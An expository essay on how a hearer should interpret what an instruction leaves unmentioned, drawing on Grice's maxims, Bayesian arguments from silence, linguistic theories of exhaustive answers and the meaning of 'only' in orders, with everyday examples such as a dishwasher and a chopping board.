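# What an Instruction Leaves Unmentioned: When an Agent May Read Meaning into Silence

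## Four ways to read what an order leaves out

An *omission* is something relevant to a task that the instruction does not mention. Practically every instruction has some, and whoever carries it out has to decide what they mean, if anything. Philosophers of language study how hearers get from what a speaker said to what the speaker wanted. Historians face the same problem when a chronicle does not mention an event that ought to be in it. Logicians and designers of AI systems face it in practice, because a program that acts on instructions needs some rule for everything they do not cover.

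After dinner, a woman says to the friend helping her clear up, "Put the plates and the glasses in the dishwasher." A dirty wooden chopping board lies on the counter in front of the glasses, but she doesn't mention it. The friend can understand her silence in at least four ways, which permit different actions.

| Reading | What he takes her silence to mean | May he wash the board? | May he move it to reach the glasses? |
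|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Only the things she named | No | Yes |
| Persistence | Leave everything else as it is | No | Only if he puts it back |
| Indifference | She does not care either way | Yes, if he likes | Yes |
| Uninformative silence | Nothing; perhaps she did not notice the board | Her silence does not settle it | Her silence does not settle it |

Exclusion and persistence are easy to confuse because the board stays dirty under both. They differ on what else he might do with it. If he hears "only the plates and the glasses", he learns what goes into the machine but not where the board should lie, whereas if he hears "leave the rest alone", he learns that she expects to find the board where it was.

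Indifference and uninformative silence also look alike from outside, because in both cases she has no wish about the board that he could go against. The difference matters if he washes it and the heat splits the wood. If she did not care what happened to the board, he stayed within what she allowed, but if she had not seen it, she had allowed nothing and may turn out to care a good deal.

### Grice's maxims of quantity

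The best-known account of how hearers draw conclusions from what a speaker did not say comes from Paul Grice, a British philosopher who studied the difference between what words mean and what people convey by using them. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice started from the idea that conversation is usually cooperative. The speakers share some purpose, and each expects the other to contribute what that purpose needs at that stage. He spelled this out in maxims under four headings: Quantity, Quality (be truthful, and have evidence), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear).

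Grice gives two maxims of Quantity. The first tells speakers to give as much information as the conversation needs at that point. The second is "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Grice thought the same expectations hold outside conversation. If he is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six.

Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much. He thought that saying too much might merely waste time, and that the demand for relevance might already cover it. The maxim seems worth keeping for orders, because it explains a large class of omissions. The woman certainly wants her friend to scrape the food off the plates first, but she left that out because he would know to do it.

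He also remarked that he had stated the maxims as if the point of talking were to exchange information, and that the scheme would have to be widened to cover directing what other people do. An order needs that widening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he held in later work that a speaker who uses an imperative means the hearer to form an intention to act. So the friend's question is about what she wants done, where the hearer of a statement would ask what she believes. With that change, his reasoning about the board runs like this:

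1. She said "the plates and the glasses". She could have said "the plates, the glasses and the board", at the cost of two more words.
2. If she wanted the board washed, saying so would have been relevant.
3. She was able to say it: she knew the board was there and nothing kept her from speaking.
4. A cooperative speaker in that position would have said it, and she did not.
5. So she does not want the board washed.

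This kind of conclusion is called a *quantity implicature*, where "implicature" is Grice's word for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. It relies on the fact that a cooperative speaker could have said more but did not, and each step of the inference can fail.

The trouble is deciding what else she could have said. She could also have said "the plates and the glasses, but not the board", which is more informative too. By the same argument, she does not want the board left out. Linguists know this problem from the word "some". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Exhaustivity Inferences*, a set of lecture slides from 2022, reduces Grice's reasoning to the question of why the speaker did not choose a stronger sentence, and points out that there are too many stronger sentences. "All of the boys were at the party" is stronger than "some of the boys were", but so is "some but not all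 of the boys were". A hearer who thought the speaker might have said either one would have to reject both, which is impossible if some of the boys were there.

In practice, hearers get past this problem. Chierchia (2017), in *Scalar Implicatures and Their Interface with Grammar*, notes that nobody takes "A or B" to mean "both" because the speaker did not add "but not both". Something must therefore limit the alternatives that hearers consider, and Chierchia looks for the limit in grammar. Grammar probably would not help the friend much. A prohibition is an ordinary thing to add to an order ("and mind the board"), so he has some reason to wonder why she did not add one.

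Whether the board was relevant depends on what she thought the job was. If it was the washing-up, the board was part of it. If it was clearing the table, and the board had never been on the table, she had no reason to mention the board, whatever she wanted done with it. Grice included "Be relevant" among his maxims but admitted that he found the questions it raises, such as how relevance shifts during a conversation, "exceedingly difficult".

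The assumption that she was able to say more can fail for several reasons. A speaker may decline to cooperate ("my lips are sealed"). A speaker may also face a clash between maxims, as in Grice's example of two people planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is less than the questioner needs, and the natural explanation is that the speaker does not know the town and could be more specific only by saying something without evidence. The hearer therefore learns about the limits of the speaker's knowledge but nothing further about the address. The woman might be in the same position if the board belongs to her flatmate and she does not know whether it can go in a dishwasher.

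Grice's list of the ways speakers fall short of a maxim does not include simple oversight, though he did not claim the list was complete. Oversight may well be the most common way that orders fall short, because people often give them while paying attention to something else.

Being able to speak also includes being free to. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, asks what people may infer when others raise no objection. She argues that the usual answer, which assumes a cooperative conversation, is an idealisation that ignores actual conditions, especially for people who are systematically marginalised. She is writing about silence in response to a claim, but a similar case can arise in the kitchen. Suppose the friend announces, "I'll do the board as well," and hears no reply. If the woman owns the house and the board, she would probably have protested if she minded. Her silence is much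 weaker evidence that she agrees if she is a lodger in his house and rather in awe of him.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. "She does not want the board washed" can mean that she has no wish to have it washed, or that she wishes it not to be washed. The exclusion reading needs the second, stronger claim, but steps 1 to 4 support only the first, which is also true if she is indifferent. Chierchia makes the same kind of point about beliefs. Grice's reasoning alone shows that the speaker is not sure of the stronger statement, and to conclude that she thinks it false, the hearer must also assume that she has an opinion on the matter. Linguists often call this the competence assumption. It can more easily be wrong about wishes, since a person may have considered the board and not care, or may never have considered it.

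Grice recognized that a hearer may think of several explanations that would each make the speaker's words cooperative. He held that if the list of explanations is open, what the speaker conveys is indeterminate too. He also held that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, for example by saying "Put the plates and the glasses in, I haven't looked at what else there is."

### The argument from silence as a calculation

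An implicature is something a speaker gets across. On Grice's definition she has to think that the hearer can work it out, so a woman who never saw the board cannot have implicated anything about it. Her silence might still be evidence. The usual illustration comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", in which someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night and the stable dog does not bark. The dog did not mean anything by keeping quiet, but Sherlock Holmes infers that it knew the thief, because it would have barked at a stranger.

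This is an *argument from silence*, which concludes that something is not so, or that someone does not want it, because a person who would have mentioned it did not. Duncan's *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) points out how much Holmes takes for granted. The dog could have been asleep, drugged as the stable boy was, or busy with food. Holmes also has no testimony that the dog was silent. He infers this because nobody mentioned a bark, but the witnesses may have been inattentive or lying.

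The strength of such an argument depends on how likely the missing remark was. Let $p$ be the probability, before she speaks, that the woman wants the board washed. Let $m$ be the probability that she mentions it if she does. Assume for now that she never mentions it if she does not. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{wants it washed} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)}$$

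With $p = 0.5$, the friend starts from even chances that she wants the board washed. If she would have mentioned the board 90% of the time when she wanted it washed, her silence lowers the probability to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, which nearly settles the matter. If she would have mentioned it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41, and the friend knows little more than he did before she spoke.

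The danger is in assuming 90% when the truth is 30%. Over 200 such evenings, she might want the board washed on 100 and say so on 30 of those. On the other 100 she does not mention it. That leaves 170 silent evenings, and on 70 of them she wanted the board washed. A friend who believes the 90% figure would expect about 15.

An error of that size can change what he ought to do. Suppose it would be twice as bad to leave the board dirty when she wanted it clean as to wash it when she did not. He should then wash it whenever the probability that she wants it washed is above one third, so he should wash it at 0.41 but not at 0.09. If the machine would ruin the board, washing it against her wishes would be the worse mistake, and he should leave it alone at either probability.

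Even the low figure of 0.09 does not establish the exclusion reading, because the remaining 0.91 covers both the case where she wants the board kept out of the machine and the case where she does not mind. The calculation as it stands does not give separate probabilities for these two cases.

It also assumes that she never mentions the board when she does not want it washed, but real speakers do issue prohibitions. Let $n$ be the probability that she says "not the board" when she wants it kept out, and leave indifference aside for simplicity. Her complete silence about the board now multiplies the odds that she wants it washed by $(1-m)/(1-n)$. If $m$ and $n$ are equal, the odds do not change, so her silence is uninformative. If she warns more readily than she asks, say with $m$ at 0.3 and $n$ at 0.6, silence raises the probability that she wants the board washed from 0.5 to about 0.64. So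 the friend needs to know how often she speaks up when she wants something done and how often she does so when she wants to prevent it.

### What historians ask for

Historians have long dealt with arguments from silence, mostly warily. Duncan reports three conditions for such arguments that John Lange collected in 1966 from handbooks of historical method. There must be a surviving document that does not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. Lange did not think such arguments were ever conclusive. He thought historians had to judge them case by case, and that demanding certainty would throw out a good deal of reasonable history.

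Few orders meet these conditions. A written packing list comes fairly close, since its author set out to name everything that goes in the suitcase. Someone who mentions the plates on the way out of the kitchen gives no sign of listing everything dirty, and can easily overlook a board on a cluttered counter.

The philosopher Timothy McGrew turned such requirements into probabilities in 2014. Milstead sets out McGrew's three questions in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. If the event happened, how probable is it that the author noticed it? If the author noticed it, how probable is it that the author recorded it? If the author recorded it, how probable is it that the record survived and that historians know of it? The product of the three answers is a cautious estimate of how likely the evidence was to turn up. It corresponds to $m$ in the kitchen example, where the questions are whether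 she saw the board, whether she would then have said something, and whether her friend would have heard it over the running tap.

The product falls quickly as the three probabilities drop. When all three are 0.9, it is about 0.73, and silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 0.5 to 0.79. When all three are 0.67, the product is 0.30, and silence raises that probability to less than 0.6. The product is also 0.30 for the woman who mentions the board only 30% of the time, but she may still be careful about asking for what she wants. If she asks for the board nine times out of ten when she has seen it, but sees it only one time in three, the result is again 0.3. A friend who assumes 0.9 may be right about how often she asks for a board she has seen but overestimate how often she sees it.

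Silence becomes weaker evidence with each further person in the chain. Milstead applies the method to Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity. Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later church historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned them. This argument involves six factors, because two writers each had to notice something, record it and have the record survive. If each factor has a probability of 0.95, the silence raises the probability that Cassels was right from 0.5 to about 0.79, but at 0.6 each it stays barely above 0.5. The same problem arises when an order reaches the friend through one of the children, because the child may have left the board out of the message.

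Nobody has a table of these probabilities, which Duncan regards as a serious objection. The test case is Paul of Tarsus, whose letters contain very little about the life of Jesus. Some readers conclude that Paul knew little about it. This conclusion depends on the premise that he "would have mentioned" more if he had known more, and Duncan does not think anyone can assign a probability to that. Bayes's theorem cannot supply the number, because it takes such probabilities as inputs. In Duncan's view, an argument from silence rests on the authority of an expert who knows the material, much as Watson and the police accept the point about the dog because it is Holmes who makes it.

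Milstead's answer is to test whether the conclusion holds across the full range of figures that anyone could reasonably grant. That seems right as far as it goes, and it suits the kitchen example well. If the friend would leave the board alone at both 0.09 and 0.41, he does not need to know which figure is correct. If the two figures point to different actions, he is still better placed than a historian of the first century. He can remember how often she has come back into the kitchen and asked why something was still dirty, and he can probably ask her, since she is likely to be in the next room.

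## A list of names given in answer to a question

The woman in the kitchen gave her order unprompted, so her friend had to guess what she would have counted as a complete list. A hearer who has asked a question has less to guess, because both people know what the list is a list of. Linguists have learned much of what they know about the exclusion reading from answers like these.

Ann asks Bob, "Who passed the examination?" and he replies, "John and Mary." Taken literally, his answer would still be true if half the class had passed too. But in many contexts Ann will take the list to be complete and conclude that nobody else passed. Schulz and van Rooij (2005) study this *exhaustive interpretation* of the answer in *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning*.

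The question also eases a difficulty from the dishwasher example. Ann has less reason to wonder why Bob did not add "but not Peter" than the friend had to wonder about the missing "but not the board". Westera (2013), in *Where the air is thin, but the view so much clearer*, argues that a "who" question typically asks only for positive answers. Someone who wants to know of as many people as possible who went to a party is not helped by hearing that Mary stayed at home. So the obvious thing for Bob to add was another name, and he did not add one.

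### The smallest set that fits the answer

Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof put this reading into a formula, the *exhaustivity operator*, in their 1984 dissertation. van Rooij and Schulz (2004), in *Exhaustive interpretation of complex sentences*, write it in a simplified form:

$$\text{exh}(F,B) = F(B) \land \neg\exists B' \subseteq D : F(B') \land B' \subset B$$

Here $D$ is the set of people under discussion, and $B$ is the set of those who passed. $F$ is the answer, treated as a condition on sets of people. For "John and Mary", the condition is that the set contains both of them. The first half of the formula requires $B$ to meet the condition, and the second half requires that no smaller set made by removing people from $B$ also meets it.

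Suppose John, Mary and Peter are the only candidates. Two sets contain both John and Mary: {John, Mary} and {John, Mary, Peter}. The larger set fails the second half, because it would still contain John and Mary if Peter were removed. The smaller set passes, because removing either person would break the condition. The answer is therefore {John, Mary}, which means Peter did not pass.

The formula also gives a good result for "John or Mary". The smallest sets that fit are {John} and {Mary}, so Ann learns that exactly one of the two passed and that Peter did not. It gives a bad result for "Not John". Every set without John fits that answer, and the smallest is the empty set, so Bob would be telling Ann that nobody passed.

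Schulz and van Rooij keep the idea but apply it to whole situations, which logicians call models. They start with every situation in which Bob's answer is true. They then discard a situation if there is another one, alike in everything else, in which the answer is still true but only some of the same people passed. The remaining situations are the *minimal models*. These are roughly the ones in which the fewest people passed, but the method compares sets of people, not numbers. If Bob says, "John, or else Mary and Peter", the situation in which only John passed and the one in which only Mary and Peter passed both rightly remain, because neither set of people contains the other.

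This change makes no difference for the plain examination answer. It helps with some theories of meaning that treat "John and Mary" as the name of a group, because the restated version compares only possible situations. Under such theories, the 1984 operator requires a case in which the group passed and neither member did. That is impossible, so the answer comes out absurd. In the restated version, the smallest possible situation in which the group passed is one in which John passed and Mary passed.

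The same rule covers some answers that contain no list. Ann asks whether Mary will win at cards, and Bob says, "Yes, if John doesn't realise that she is bluffing." His words allow for Mary to win even if John does realise. The rule excludes that situation because Bob's answer is also true if John realises and Mary loses. So Ann takes "if" to mean "if and only if".

Further information can undo all these conclusions. If Bob adds, "Oh, and Peter", Ann gives up her belief that Peter did not pass. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. The rule of smallest situations is closely related to circumscription, a method that John McCarthy devised for common-sense reasoning in AI.

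### What the questioner wants to know

Ann takes out a cigarette and asks, "Who has a light?" Bob says, "John." The exchange has the same form as before, but Ann does not normally conclude that John is the only person there with a lighter, because she needed only one name. Schulz and van Rooij call this a mention-some reading, as opposed to the mention-all reading of the examination answer.

In intermediate cases, the inference holds for only some of the people who weren't named. Suppose Mr Smith asks one of his employees who was at yesterday's meeting and the employee answers, "John and Mary." Mr Smith may conclude that none of his other employees went, but he learns nothing about people from elsewhere. If he and the employee both know that he is worried about rivals from other companies, he will conclude that John and Mary were the only rivals there.

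A poker player who says that he had "two aces" lets the others infer that he had no third ace and no pair of kings, since either would have made a better hand. He may well have held a seven, a nine and the king of spades, because those cards would not have improved it. If Bob says that he can jump five metres, Ann may infer that he cannot jump a centimetre further if she wanted a precise figure, but only that he cannot jump six metres if she wanted a rough idea.

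In each case an omission is meaningful only if the answerer knows that the questioner cares about what was left out. Suppose Mr Smith is asking about rivals, but his employee thinks he is checking up on his staff. The employee names only the two colleagues who went. The answer contains nothing false, but Mr Smith concludes from it that no rivals were there.

Schulz and van Rooij turn the rule into arithmetic. Let $DP$ be the set of propositions that the questioner wants to choose between. The value of a piece of information $p$ is the amount by which it raises the probability of the best-supported proposition in that set:

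$$UV(p) = \max_{q \in DP} P(q \mid p) - \max_{q \in DP} P(q)$$

In an example with just John and Mary, three situations are equally likely: only John passed, only Mary did, or both did. Ann wants to know which is true, and each starts with a probability of 1/3. If Bob answers "John passed", two situations remain possible and the highest probability rises to 1/2, a gain of 1/6. If he answers "John and Mary passed", only one remains, a gain of 2/3. Since the second name would tell Ann more of what she wants to know, she may conclude that Mary didn't pass if Bob leaves it out.

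In the cigarette example, Ann only wants someone she can ask for a light. The propositions "John has a light" and "Mary has a light" each start at 2/3, because each is true in two of the three situations. The answer "John has a light" raises the first to certainty, a gain of 1/3. The answer "John and Mary have a light" also gains 1/3. Since the second name adds no gain, Ann can't infer anything when it is left out.

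If the friend in the kitchen had asked, "What needs to go in the dishwasher?", the reply "the plates and the glasses" would have given him good grounds for leaving the board out. If he had asked, "What can I put in to fill it up?", he could have concluded nothing about the board from the same reply. He had asked neither question, so he had to work out which one her order answered.

### From "he did not say so" to "it is not so"

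The rule of smallest situations describes what Ann concludes, but not why she is entitled to conclude it. The usual explanation, from Grice, has two stages. Ann wanted the full list, so she first infers from Bob's silence about Peter that he does not believe Peter passed. She then infers that he believes Peter did not pass. Linguists call this second inference the epistemic step.

To take the step, Ann needs the *competence assumption* from the dishwasher example, which here means that Bob has an opinion about Peter one way or the other. She must also trust that his opinion is right. Westera traces the competence assumption to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1867 about a man who says he saw some of your children today. You may infer that he did not see them all, but only if you presuppose that he knew whether those he saw were all of them.

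Schulz and van Rooij show how much the assumption contributes. Let Mary and Peter be the only candidates, and let Bob answer, "Mary." There are four possibilities:

- Bob knows that both passed.
- Bob knows that Mary passed and Peter did not.
- Bob knows about Mary but not about Peter, who in fact did not pass.
- Bob knows about Mary but not about Peter, who in fact passed.

If Bob is cooperative, Ann can rule out the first possibility. Three remain, and in the last she would be wrong about Peter. She rules out the last two by assuming that Bob is as well informed as his answer allows. Schulz and van Rooij prove that this procedure leads to the same conclusions as the rule of smallest situations, as long as the answer contains no words such as "perhaps" and the context supplies no earlier information. So a hearer who treats a list as complete also assumes that the speaker did not leave names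 out through ignorance, even if the formula contains nothing about what the speaker knows.

The qualification "as his answer allows" is needed for answers like "John or Mary". If Bob were fully informed, he would have said which of them passed. Ann therefore has to suppose that he doesn't know whether John passed or whether Mary passed, but does know that they did not both pass. Chierchia regards this as a weakness in the Gricean account, because each name is plainly relevant to the question and it is odd that the competence assumption applies to "both" but not to the individual names.

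Hearers do not always take the second step. When Bob says, "As far as I know, Peter", Ann learns only that he knows of nobody else. Most of the people Schulz and van Rooij consulted understood "Not John" similarly, as all the speaker could say on the subject.

### Must the hearer assume that the speaker knows?

In *Attentional Pragmatics*, Westera (2022) argues directly against the competence assumption, on the grounds that it does not seem rational to suppose without evidence that other people have made up their minds about whatever they are asked.

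Defenders of the assumption can point out that the inference disappears when a speaker admits to not knowing, as in "I'm not sure about Alf, but Beth was there." They can also cite experiments by Breheny, Ferguson and Katsos (2013), who showed participants a scene and tracked their eye movements to see how they understood a speaker's description of it. Participants drew the exhaustive conclusion much less strongly when they knew the speaker couldn't see part of the scene.

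Westera thinks this evidence misses the point. In these cases, the listener knows that the speaker doesn't have the full answer, and nobody expects a complete list from a person who cannot give one. A better test would leave open whether the speaker knows. In Westera's example, someone says "I may be asking the wrong person" and then asks who was at the picnic. The other person replies, with a falling tone, that John was there, and Bob, Mary and Sue. The questioner still takes the list to be complete. Westera put a Dutch version to nine people, and eight of them agreed. Nine is very few, but a larger study by Dieuleveut, Chemla and Spector (2019) also found that people can take a list to be complete without first assuming that the speaker knows the full answer.

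Westera instead proposes that speakers should assert the relevant things they believe and also draw attention to every relevant thing they think possible. If Bob had thought that Peter might have passed, he should have said something like "and perhaps Peter". He did not mention Peter at all, so the strong conclusion that he thinks Peter did not pass follows in one step.

It also deals with a puzzle that Westera takes up in *An attention-based explanation for some exhaustivity operators*. "John is there" and "John is there, or both John and Mary" are both true exactly when John is there, but only the first suggests that Mary is not. A theory based only on how much information the speaker gave cannot distinguish the two answers, but the second draws attention to Mary.

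A defender of the two-stage account could reply that the questioner at the picnic learns from the answer itself that the other person knows. Westera shares this intuition but objects that it does not explain how the answer conveys the right amount of knowledge. "John or Mary" has to convey that the speaker knows about "both" but not about either one alone. Some linguists, including Schulz and van Rooij, have suggested that a falling tone conveys this, but Westera answers that nobody has fitted the suggestion into a wider theory of intonation.

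Buccola and Haida (2019) instead count the speaker's own beliefs among the relevant facts, so a cooperative speaker who is unsure about Peter ought to say so. The strong conclusion then often follows from Grice's reasoning without a separate assumption. Westera thinks this makes relevance too broad, because a conversation about who came is not usually about what the speaker believes.

Ann can also overcome her doubts by weighing evidence in the ordinary way. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that Bob knows who was at the picnic. Suppose too that people who know the full answer list names without hedging 90% of the time, while people who know only part of it do so 10% of the time and otherwise hedge. If Bob lists names without hedging, the probability that he knows rises from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. If half of the partly informed people left out the hedge, it would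 rise only to about 0.31. With these invented figures, Ann need not assume competence in advance, but she does need to know how reliably people hedge.

Westera's rule also depends on Peter crossing Bob's mind, since Bob cannot otherwise draw attention to him. If Bob has forgotten that Peter sat the examination, he leaves him out without thinking that Peter failed, and Ann is still misled. A question at least prompts the answerer to run through the candidates, but someone who gives an order on the way out of the kitchen has had no such prompt.

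### A silent "only"

Groenendijk and Stokhof would have preferred to explain exhaustive answers by Grice's reasoning, but could not see how to make it work. Chierchia, building on work by the linguist Danny Fox and others, explains them by grammar instead. On this view, a sentence can contain an unpronounced "only". A precedent is "Sue and Mary ate a pizza", which can mean that they ate one each, although the speaker never says "each". Bob's answer is then ambiguous between "John and Mary" and "only John and Mary", and Ann resolves the ambiguity as she would any other.

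If that is right, Bob has asserted that nobody else passed, and he has said something false if Peter did. On the Gricean view, he has only misled Ann. The difference matters little to her in practice, because if Bob forgot Peter, she ends up with the same mistaken belief on either account.

Fox's best-known argument, from 2014, is a thought experiment about a game show. Five of a hundred boxes contain a million dollars each. The host knows which, and gives hints. She says, "There is money in box 20 or 25." In ordinary conversation, hearers would conclude that the speaker does not know which of the two boxes has money and that they do not both have it. Contestants will not draw the first conclusion, since they know that the host is holding back. According to Fox, they still draw the second. That is awkward for Grice's account, in which both conclusions depend on the speaker giving all the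 relevant information she has. If the second conclusion comes from a silent "only", it does not depend on this.

Westera replies that the host may withhold what she knows and may mention boxes she knows to be empty, but must still mention every relevant possibility she considers open. Since she did not mention "both", she does not consider it open. Zumchak and Schwarz (2026), in *Gricean views of exhaustification*, find a gap in this reply. Westera defines what a speaker must mention in terms of the rule about what a speaker may mention, but suspends the rule about what a speaker may mention for the game show. Without that rule, the host would have to mention every relevant possibility, including those she knows to be false. Omitting "both" would then violate this requirement, and the audience could infer nothing from the omission.

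Zumchak and Schwarz offer two repairs to the pragmatic account. One states the duty to mention open possibilities without referring to the suspended rule. The other only weakens that rule, so that at least one of the possibilities the host mentions must be open. Either repair restores the inference, and they do not choose between them. The game show example therefore supports the grammatical account less clearly than before, though the repaired pragmatic account departs somewhat from Grice's.

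Inferences inside longer sentences are probably harder for Grice's side to explain. Chierchia discusses the instruction to talk to the students if some of them are having difficulties. On its own, the instruction also covers the case where all of them are. If the speaker then gives a different instruction for that case, the hearer has to reinterpret the first "some" as "some but not all". Grice's reasoning applies to what a speaker asserts, and the speaker hasn't asserted the "if" part.

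However, some examples of this kind don't count against pragmatics. Chierchia had argued that no theory working on whole utterances could explain why "John ate the apples or some of the pears" suggests that he did not eat all the pears. Van Rooij and Schulz answer that such arguments defeat only the simplest such theory. Applying the 1984 operator to the whole answer produces this reading.

The grammatical account must also explain when the silent "only" is present. One proposal is that hearers prefer the strongest available meaning. Westera finds this as arbitrary as the competence assumption, since a sensible hearer would prefer the most likely meaning. Chierchia suggests that speakers signal the "only" by displaying confidence, but does not say what this involves. Politeness and secrecy can also make the inference disappear. Zumchak and Schwarz note that Grice's account predicts this without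 further assumptions, because a speaker may have left something out to be tactful.

*Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) reports an experiment that partly supports each side. The Rational Speech Act framework is a family of mathematical models in which a hearer reasons about a speaker who weighs being informative against saving effort. Its basic form predicts, oddly, that if everyone already expects Mary and Peter to come together, a speaker can save effort by saying "Mary came", and the hearer will understand that both did. Cremers and colleagues found no sign that people understand the sentence this way. The models that fitted best had a separate mechanism for exhaustive readings, which favours the grammatical explanation. But people's choice of what to say did depend on what was likely beforehand, as reasoning about speakers would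 predict.

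## "Just take one": what "only" does in an order

An unspoken "only" in Bob's answer would mean that nobody else passed the examination. In an order, even a spoken "only" can leave the hearer unsure whether he may do more than the order mentions. Suppose a host holds out a bowl of strawberries and says, "Just take one." If the bowl is nearly empty, she wants her guest to take no more than one. If it is full and the guest has politely refused, she is asking him to take at least one, and she won't mind if he takes five.

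Thomas (2021), in *Taking stock of theories of the imperative*, finds the same two readings of "just" in everyday American English. A speaker who says "Just give me the facts" is asking the hearer to add nothing else, but a speaker who says "Just give me five minutes" is not asking the hearer to leave after five.

Answers are simpler than orders. Peter either passed or did not, so if Bob rules out one possibility, Ann is left with the other. But a speaker can require an act, forbid it or do neither. A guest who knows that his host does not require him to take a second strawberry therefore still does not know whether he may take one.

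### Where the "only" goes

Linguists call this an ambiguity of scope. It arises when a sentence combines two operations and its meaning depends on which applies to the other. In "she requires him not to wash the board", "not" applies to the washing, while in "she does not require him to wash the board", it applies to the requirement. With "only", the two readings are "she requires that he take only one" and "the only thing she requires is that he take one". In the table, $\Box$ stands for "the speaker requires that", and $q$ for any further act, such as taking a second strawberry.

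| Reading | What holds of each further act | The second strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| She requires that he do only X | $\Box\neg q$ | He must not take it |
| The only thing she requires is X | $\neg\Box q$ | He need not take it |

Thomas builds on a theory by Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer, in which someone who gives an order publicly commits to a preference. If "just" belongs inside the order, the host commits to preferring that the guest take no more than one. If it applies to the whole order, she merely doesn't commit to preferring that he take more.

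A boss can say, "You just have to work until five today, but could you work until six?" However, "Just work until five today, but could you work until six?" sounds odd. Thomas explains that the order conveys that the boss is not asking for work past five, and the question then asks for it. So even on its milder reading, "just" in an order rules out further requests as well as further obligations.

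Haida and Repp, in *'Only' in Imperatives*, describe the same pair of readings for "only". If someone announces a plan to paint some tables and is told, "Only paint the round table!", they are forbidden to paint the others. If someone who was supposed to paint all the tables complains of being tired and is told the same thing, painting the others becomes optional.

The tired painter still has to paint the round table, but the eager painter doesn't and can reasonably reply, "OK, if I do some painting." With the eager painter, the speaker has forbidden the other tables without requiring the round one, although the sentence looks like an order to paint it.

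Speakers differ on how freely "only" allows the milder reading. Thomas holds that "Only take one strawberry" can only set a limit. Haida and Repp accept both readings but report that some speakers prefer "just" for the milder one. Some British speakers also told them that "Paint only the round table!", with "only" after the verb, can be read only as a command.

Japanese has the same ambiguity. *Exhaustivity in Imperatives* (Ihara, 2018) examines the word "dake" ("only"). Said to someone who drank far too much last night, "Only drink water!" forbids him to drink anything else. Said to someone who has a weak head for alcohol but feels obliged to join in, it means that he need not drink beer, sake or wine. Ihara derives both readings from the position of "dake" relative to an "ought" in the meaning of the Japanese imperative. Another analysis applies "dake" to the act of ordering, which gives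 "I am not ordering you to drink beer." That fits the second reading but is too weak for the prohibition.

Scope may not be the whole explanation. Haida and Repp show that on Magdalena Kaufmann's theory of imperatives, "only" can stay inside the order in both cases. The tired painter wants to avoid painting but also to please the speaker. On this theory, the speaker's words mean that painting only the round table is the best outcome by the painter's own wishes. This can be true only if the speaker would no longer mind the other tables staying unpainted. The speaker is the authority on that, so the painter believes it.

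Either way, the hearer needs to know the background. In all these examples, "only" is a limit if the hearer was inclined to do more, and a relief if they were reluctant to do so much.

### Orders without "only"

The order about the plates and the glasses contained no "only", but suppose the friend hears it as a complete list of what she requires. He may then conclude that she does not require him to wash the board, which is the second row of the table. The exclusion reading needs the first row, in which she requires him not to wash anything else, and he can't conclude that just because her list is complete.

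Schwager (2005), in *Exhaustive imperatives*, offers a definition of a complete requirement. In simplified form, $p$ is all that someone requires if

$$\Box p \land \forall q\,(\Box q \rightarrow p \text{ entails } q)$$

In words, the speaker requires $p$, and anything else she requires already follows from $p$. Schwager's example is the claim that you must have a lot of money to get into a good university. A hearer can sensibly ask, "Really? And that's all?" The question makes no sense if the speaker said "you must, for example, have a lot of money", because "for example" implies that there may be other requirements. The hearer can also reply, "Yes, but there is more to it than that!" This reply accepts the claim and denies only that it is complete, so the speaker probably did not assert that it was complete.

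In the kitchen example, forbidding the friend to wash the board means requiring him not to wash it. If washing the plates and glasses is all she requires, she does not require him to leave the board unwashed. Under this definition, a complete list of her requirements would therefore support the indifference reading and contradict the exclusion reading.

That is too strong for most real orders. She also requires him not to throw the glasses at the wall, though she did not list that. People usually list the acts they want and leave standing prohibitions to common sense. So the friend may conclude that she isn't asking him to do any more washing-up, but he may not conclude that she would be happy for him to do more or that she would object.

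Most of the evidence on how readily people infer the exclusion without an "only" comes from statements rather than orders. Ronai and Fagen (2025), in *Experimental evidence for variation across exclusive modifiers*, asked people what they would conclude from sentences such as "The student is intelligent." Averaged over 51 such sentences, participants inferred that the speaker rejected the stronger description, here "brilliant", 34.3% of the time. The rate was 52.9% with "just", 63.2% with "only" and 80.2% with "merely".

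Even with "only", therefore, the inference was far from certain. One likely reason is that "only intelligent" can rule out either a higher degree of the same quality or other qualities, such as charm. Similarly, "only rinse the plates" may mean that the friend should not scrub them, or that he should leave the glasses alone.

### Some everyday orders

A neighbour looking after a house finds a note that reads, "Feed the cat and water the plants." She doesn't have to bring in the post, but nobody would object if she did. She may not repaint the kitchen. Neither task is in the note, so the difference comes from what she knows about owners and houses.

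Invitations seem to support the exclusion reading better. If a man asks his wife to invite Ann and Ben to dinner, she probably shouldn't invite Peter as well, but that may be because there are only four chairs. If he is planning a large garden party, the same request leaves her free to invite Peter.

A harder case is a locksmith whose customer asks him to open a desk drawer. Nobody would think he may open the filing cabinet too, and here the exclusion reading seems right without any special knowledge about cabinets. But he had no right to open anything before she asked. Her order also gave him permission, and a complete list of permissions forbids everything not on it. If $\Diamond$ means "the speaker permits", completeness now gives $\neg\Diamond q$ for each further act $q$, which is the same as $\Box\neg q$.

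Schwager finds a similar pattern in advice about giving up smoking. If the only way to stop smoking is to quit buying cigarettes, a smoker who wants to stop must quit buying them. A complete list of possibilities means that something on it is required, whereas a complete list of requirements leaves everything else optional.

So it matters whether the friend needed the woman's order before he could touch her things. If he lives there, he was already free to wash a chopping board, and her list tells him only what she is asking for. If he is visiting for the first time, his position may be closer to the locksmith's.

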